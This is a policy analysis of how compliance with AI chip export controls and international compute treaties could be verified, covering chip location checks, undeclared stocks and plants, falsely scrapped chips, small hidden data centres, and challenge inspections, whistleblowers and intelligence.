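Customers may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to monitor their data centres. IAPS responds that reply-time checks let owners prove roughly where their chips are, and do not allow invasive monitoring without their cooperation. That is a fair answer for a check that locates a chip only to within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips, memory and power. A competitor could learn a lot from those figures, and BIS doesn't need them to establish which country a chip is in. Nvidia could meet much of the objection by sending officials only the chip's identity and the timing result.

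The security objection is that any remote channel into a chip gives attackers a way in, and that a remote off switch would be worse. According to Jacobs, Nvidia responds that customers install and manage Fleet Intelligence themselves and can inspect its open-source code, and that the software cannot disable a chip. But an operator who controls the software can also remove it. The 5G design has an off switch that a smuggler could not remove without breaking into the package, but a fault in the permit system or an attack on it could stop thousands of legitimately owned chips. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act does not require an off switch, which seems wise while nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on real accelerators.

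Ansari argues that because tamper-proof hardware is unattainable, the right standard is hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. On that view, a location check is useful even if it can be defeated, provided that defeating it is expensive and likely to leave traces that an inspector can find.

Claims about how the bill would affect sales rest more on assertion than evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that it would hurt chip exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, three companies that develop location technology, told Congress that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, and acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill. (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays this from an NBC report.) The effect probably depends on the buyer. A Malaysian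 cloud company that now needs a licence might welcome tracking if it brought faster approval. A German company that can already buy freely would get only extra work, and might be more inclined to consider chips from suppliers that don't track them.

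## Chips and factories that were never declared

Every location check starts from a list of chips that should respond. A state that leaves 50,000 accelerators off its list can pass every test on the chips it did list, because they respond on time and their serial numbers match. Its declaration is correct about those chips but incomplete.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show inspectors a data centre that it has, but it can't show them that it has no others. Inspectors can still limit how much might be hidden if they know how many chips exist:

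chips possibly hidden = chips ever made − chips found at declared sites − chips proven destroyed

If 10 million accelerators are on record and inspectors have accounted for 9.6 million, at most 400,000 should be hidden. More could be hidden if the records of chips made before reporting began have gaps, a secret plant made uncounted chips, or some chips listed as destroyed still work. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production would make the calculation misleading.

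### What nuclear inspectors missed

The safeguards agreements that states signed from the 1970s let IAEA inspectors check nuclear material at declared sites. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these agreements. Instead, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which the inspectors failed to detect. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had come close to making a bomb this way, and governments pushed the IAEA to widen its access.

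The result was the Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must also report uranium mines, closed facilities, some research, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. But under the IAEA's model text, which Baker quotes, a state that cannot provide access for sampling "shall make every reasonable effort" to meet the agency's requirements at nearby locations or by other means.

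Baker concludes that this stronger system has had no known major failure but is nearly untested. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme with the protocol in force. Inspectors there found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, at least some of which other governments had told them about. Baker considers such information irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

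Processing uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can find on a swab, but accelerators leave no trace in a room once they are removed. Owning accelerators is also normal. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997. Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because a large AI system takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas the plutonium for a bomb fits in a small box.

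### Chips made before reporting began

If a treaty took effect in 2027, tens of millions of H100-equivalents would already be in use. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million, and shipments at the late-2025 rate would have added about 18 million during 2026. Leaving 1% of that total undeclared would hide about 380,000 H100-equivalents.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that existing chips "would be a challenge" to track, though it might be possible to trace many of them retrospectively. Past sales records would be the best evidence. Chip designers and server makers could hand over the serial numbers they shipped and the names of the first buyers, and owners would then have to account for each number. If a reseller has since closed, inspectors may be unable to trace its chips any further, but they would still know which chips were missing and whom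 to ask first.

Inspectors could estimate how many chips are missing without tracing every one. If they picked 1,000 serial numbers at random from a list of 10 million and could not find 50 of the chips, about 500,000 of the listed chips would be missing, give or take 135,000. This would work well for Nvidia's chips. It would work less well for Huawei's, because the list would come from a company that answers to one of the states under inspection, and outside estimates of its output differ so much that only a very large omission from the list would show up.

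Some owners would have reasons unrelated to the treaty to not declare their chips. A Chinese company with smuggled H100s might fear that registering them would expose its suppliers to prosecution. Governments could promise not to use the register in smuggling cases, which would probably make it more complete but would let some smugglers go free.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. The number of working hidden chips would indeed fall, but slowly. Even if 5% failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years. But Koopmanschap and Barten also note that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system. A hidden stock that was too small to matter at the start could therefore become large enough later.

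### A plant that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten say that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. They expect this to remain true for some years, but cite no evidence. The supply chain gives the claim some support, since ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and a new plant could hardly obtain one without ASML knowing.

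The claim is weaker for chips that are a generation or two behind. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without using extreme ultraviolet machines, and about three A100s match the processing performance of one H100. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines but makes processors for Huawei.

A secret plant could be small by industry standards and still make thousands of accelerators a month. With the dies per wafer, yield and packaging losses of the hypothetical plant described earlier, a line starting 500 wafers a month would make nearly 10,000 accelerators, or about 4,300 if the yield were 30%. The higher output would require 84,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory a month, and unexplained deliveries on that scale might be easier to notice than the building.

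A state could also make undeclared accelerators without a secret foundry. A declared foundry could report accelerator wafers as phone wafers, or good dies as scrap, and send the dies to a secret packaging plant. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield, but a state that wanted 50,000 hidden accelerators might accept a small plant that wasted many dies. Inspectors should therefore look for undeclared packaging plants as well as undeclared foundries.

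The chips themselves could reveal either kind of plant. An accelerator whose die matches no declared wafer must have come from undeclared production. TechInsights traced Huawei's dies to TSMC by taking a chip apart. Purchases of lithography machines, spare parts, blank wafers and memory could also provide leads. The Additional Protocol's rule on centrifuge factories suggests also requiring states to declare every plant capable of making accelerators, whatever it makes now, and the makers of its equipment. Harack and colleagues add that money and engineers committed to declared production cannot be used for secret production, which allows a rough estimate of how large a secret programme could be.

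The history of nuclear safeguards is a reason not to rely for long on the difficulty of making chips. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators of the early agreements thought that intelligence agencies would find secret nuclear plants, and that most states could not master the whole fuel cycle alone. Baker notes that the experts offer little evidence for this explanation. For chips, the equivalent assumption about technical difficulty would fail if China built its own extreme ultraviolet machines, or if designers got much more out of older manufacturing processes. The MIRI draft's halt on unmonitored production would not stop a secret plant, because officials can only halt production at plants they know about.

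### Chips written off as scrapped, lost or destroyed

Owners of AI accelerators could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Published estimates of annual failure rates range from about 0.45% to 5%, so an owner of 100,000 chips whose real rate was 0.45% could plausibly claim 5% and hide about 4,550 working chips a year. Across 10 million chips, owners could hide about 455,000 a year. Failure statistics are too uncertain to expose this fraud, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips.

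Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that verifiers follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Under the MIRI draft, officials would oversee the destruction. A dead chip may be unable to sign a challenge, so a laboratory might have to read the identifier burned into the die to confirm which chip it was.

After a fire or shipwreck, there may be no chips left to examine. Inspectors could ask the insurer, the shipping company or the fire service for records, although a state could falsify these if it controlled all three. A treaty could reduce the motive to fake losses by counting lost chips against the state's allowance until someone found proof of their destruction.

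Many scrapped accelerators will probably still work, because companies retire them when newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. The old ones remain useful to anyone who can't buy replacements. If a chip that its owner listed as destroyed later responded to a location check or was found in a server, that would prove the record false.

### How small a hidden data centre can be

Hidden chips have to run somewhere to be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as smaller clusters become dangerous, finding hidden capacity becomes infeasible before keeping monitored sites within the rules or bringing new chips under control does.

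A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Its computers fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Satellite analysts can notice cooling towers on a building that small, because only about 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

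The 10-megawatt detection limit rests on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that study, Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail. The limit also applies only to sites that are not hidden, and a state could put a data centre underground or inside a factory with its own cooling plant.

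More efficient chips also let a state fit more computing power under the same limit. By Epoch AI's figures for power per installed chip, 10 megawatts would run about 6,800 H100s or 4,800 B200s, and the B200s would have the computing power of about 12,000 H100s.

Electricity records would narrow the search for undeclared sites but not finish it, because many declared or unrelated sites also use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too.

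Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on the treaty's limit on training runs. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten also list plans by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre that set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% of their peak speed.

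| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the highest limit but very little to enforce the lowest. Even the highest would be harder to enforce if developers could spread training over many sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will lose little efficiency. If so, a state could divide 100,000 chips among a hundred sites that each looked like an ordinary commercial building.

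### Whether a million is an upper bound

Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million chips in the largest hidden cluster is no more certain than the estimate of total output it is based on. They also assume that further research will find owners for most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents they treat as untraced. Without that assumption, the same reasoning gives a limit of 4.5 million.

Even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips, though it looked only for large facilities. A known owner could hide some of its chips, particularly if its government asked it to, and chips from a secret plant would not appear in the count. The figure of a million is therefore a guess at how many chips would still have no known owner after more research, and the number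 of hidden chips could be higher.

A million chips, however, is probably far too high a limit on the size of a single cluster. A million H100s would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, nearly 150 times the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so a large hidden stock would more likely be spread over many small sites.

### Challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence

The available remedies help with different gaps.

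| Remedy | Chips from before reporting began | Undeclared plant | False write-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales records | Identify the missing chips | Little help | Give serial numbers to look for |
| Challenge inspection | Needs an address | Needs an address | Can examine the scrap |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Can supply the address | Can supply the address | Can report the fraud |
| All chips at monitored sites | Any chip elsewhere is a violation | The same | The same |
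| Halt to production | No help | Any working plant is a violation | No help |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site that another party finds suspicious. Andersson Sundén and colleagues (Uppsala University, 2026) argue that states do not request one when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but their article gives no figures for this claim. The claim is plausible, and the problem could be worse for AI chips, because the states most able to hide a large stock are great powers themselves.

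One proposal is for anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This could work well at declared sites, but a secret data centre would send no such data, and the power figures for the area might come from the government hiding it.

Harack and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a state might demand access to a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement. An annual quota could help with both by making requests routine and limiting their number. American and Soviet (later Russian) missile inspectors had quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year, according to Baker, but they visited only declared sites.

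Inspectors also have to arrive before the chips are moved. Ten thousand accelerators fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and if the site gets a day's notice, a well-prepared crew might remove many of those servers in that time. The power supply and cooling equipment would be much harder to remove, so inspectors should examine those even if the racks are empty.

Whistleblowers could supply the address that a challenge inspection needs. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) supports a bill that two senators introduced in April 2025. The bill would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. It is modelled on a programme at the SEC, the US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. At the maximum fine, someone who reported the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case could in theory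 have earned $100 million to $300 million.

That would require BIS to collect the fine. Grunewald acknowledges that many smugglers are small foreign resellers that BIS cannot easily reach or that could not pay. Their employees would have little reason to take the risk. Fixed rewards might work better in those cases, and BIS could pay them from the fund that the bill would create out of other penalties. But penalties have brought in only $13 million in the median year since 1996, so the rewards would have to be modest.

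Money is even less likely to be enough when the violator is a government, because someone who reports a secret state data centre risks prison. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and verifiers, so that a meeting does not mark anyone as an informer. They are relatively optimistic about people as a source of evidence, counting whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six "layers" that could each verify an entire agreement, and treating satellites and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under water, but it might then need help from one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's staff could talk.

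The number of people who would know is uncertain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could run a hidden cluster with a smaller, carefully vetted team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical because they expect a state with a lot at stake to employ only loyal people and keep witnesses away from inspectors.

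Intelligence agencies can search without the suspected state's consent but may not want to share what they find, because that could expose a source. Harack and colleagues conclude that intelligence can support cooperative inspections but not replace them. The IAEA has worked in roughly this way, with governments supplying tips and inspectors collecting evidence that other states can trust.

### Gathering all chips in one system, or making no more

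The MIRI draft would move chips into monitored facilities, an approach Koopmanschap and Barten adopt in their analysis. This would not find hidden chips, but it would make the evidence much easier to interpret, because inspectors who found a rack of accelerators in a warehouse would not have to work out whether the owner had a legitimate use for it. However, honest owners would lose control over where their hardware is. Harack and colleagues also expect armed forces to resist revealing where their chips are, since an enemy could target them.

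Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt to production as the last resort if tracking new chips fails. After a halt, hidden stocks could grow only through secret plants. Chips already hidden would remain, and would become more valuable because nobody could buy new ones.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verification as a whole. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but theirs depends on researchers solving a long list of technical problems.

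Much of the disagreement with Koopmanschap and Barten is about how small a violation inspectors must be able to find. Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They want verification to cover the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences, so a few hundred missing chips would matter little. The MIRI draft sets the threshold for registering a cluster at only 16 H100s, and no proposed method could reliably find one that small if its owner wanted to hide it.
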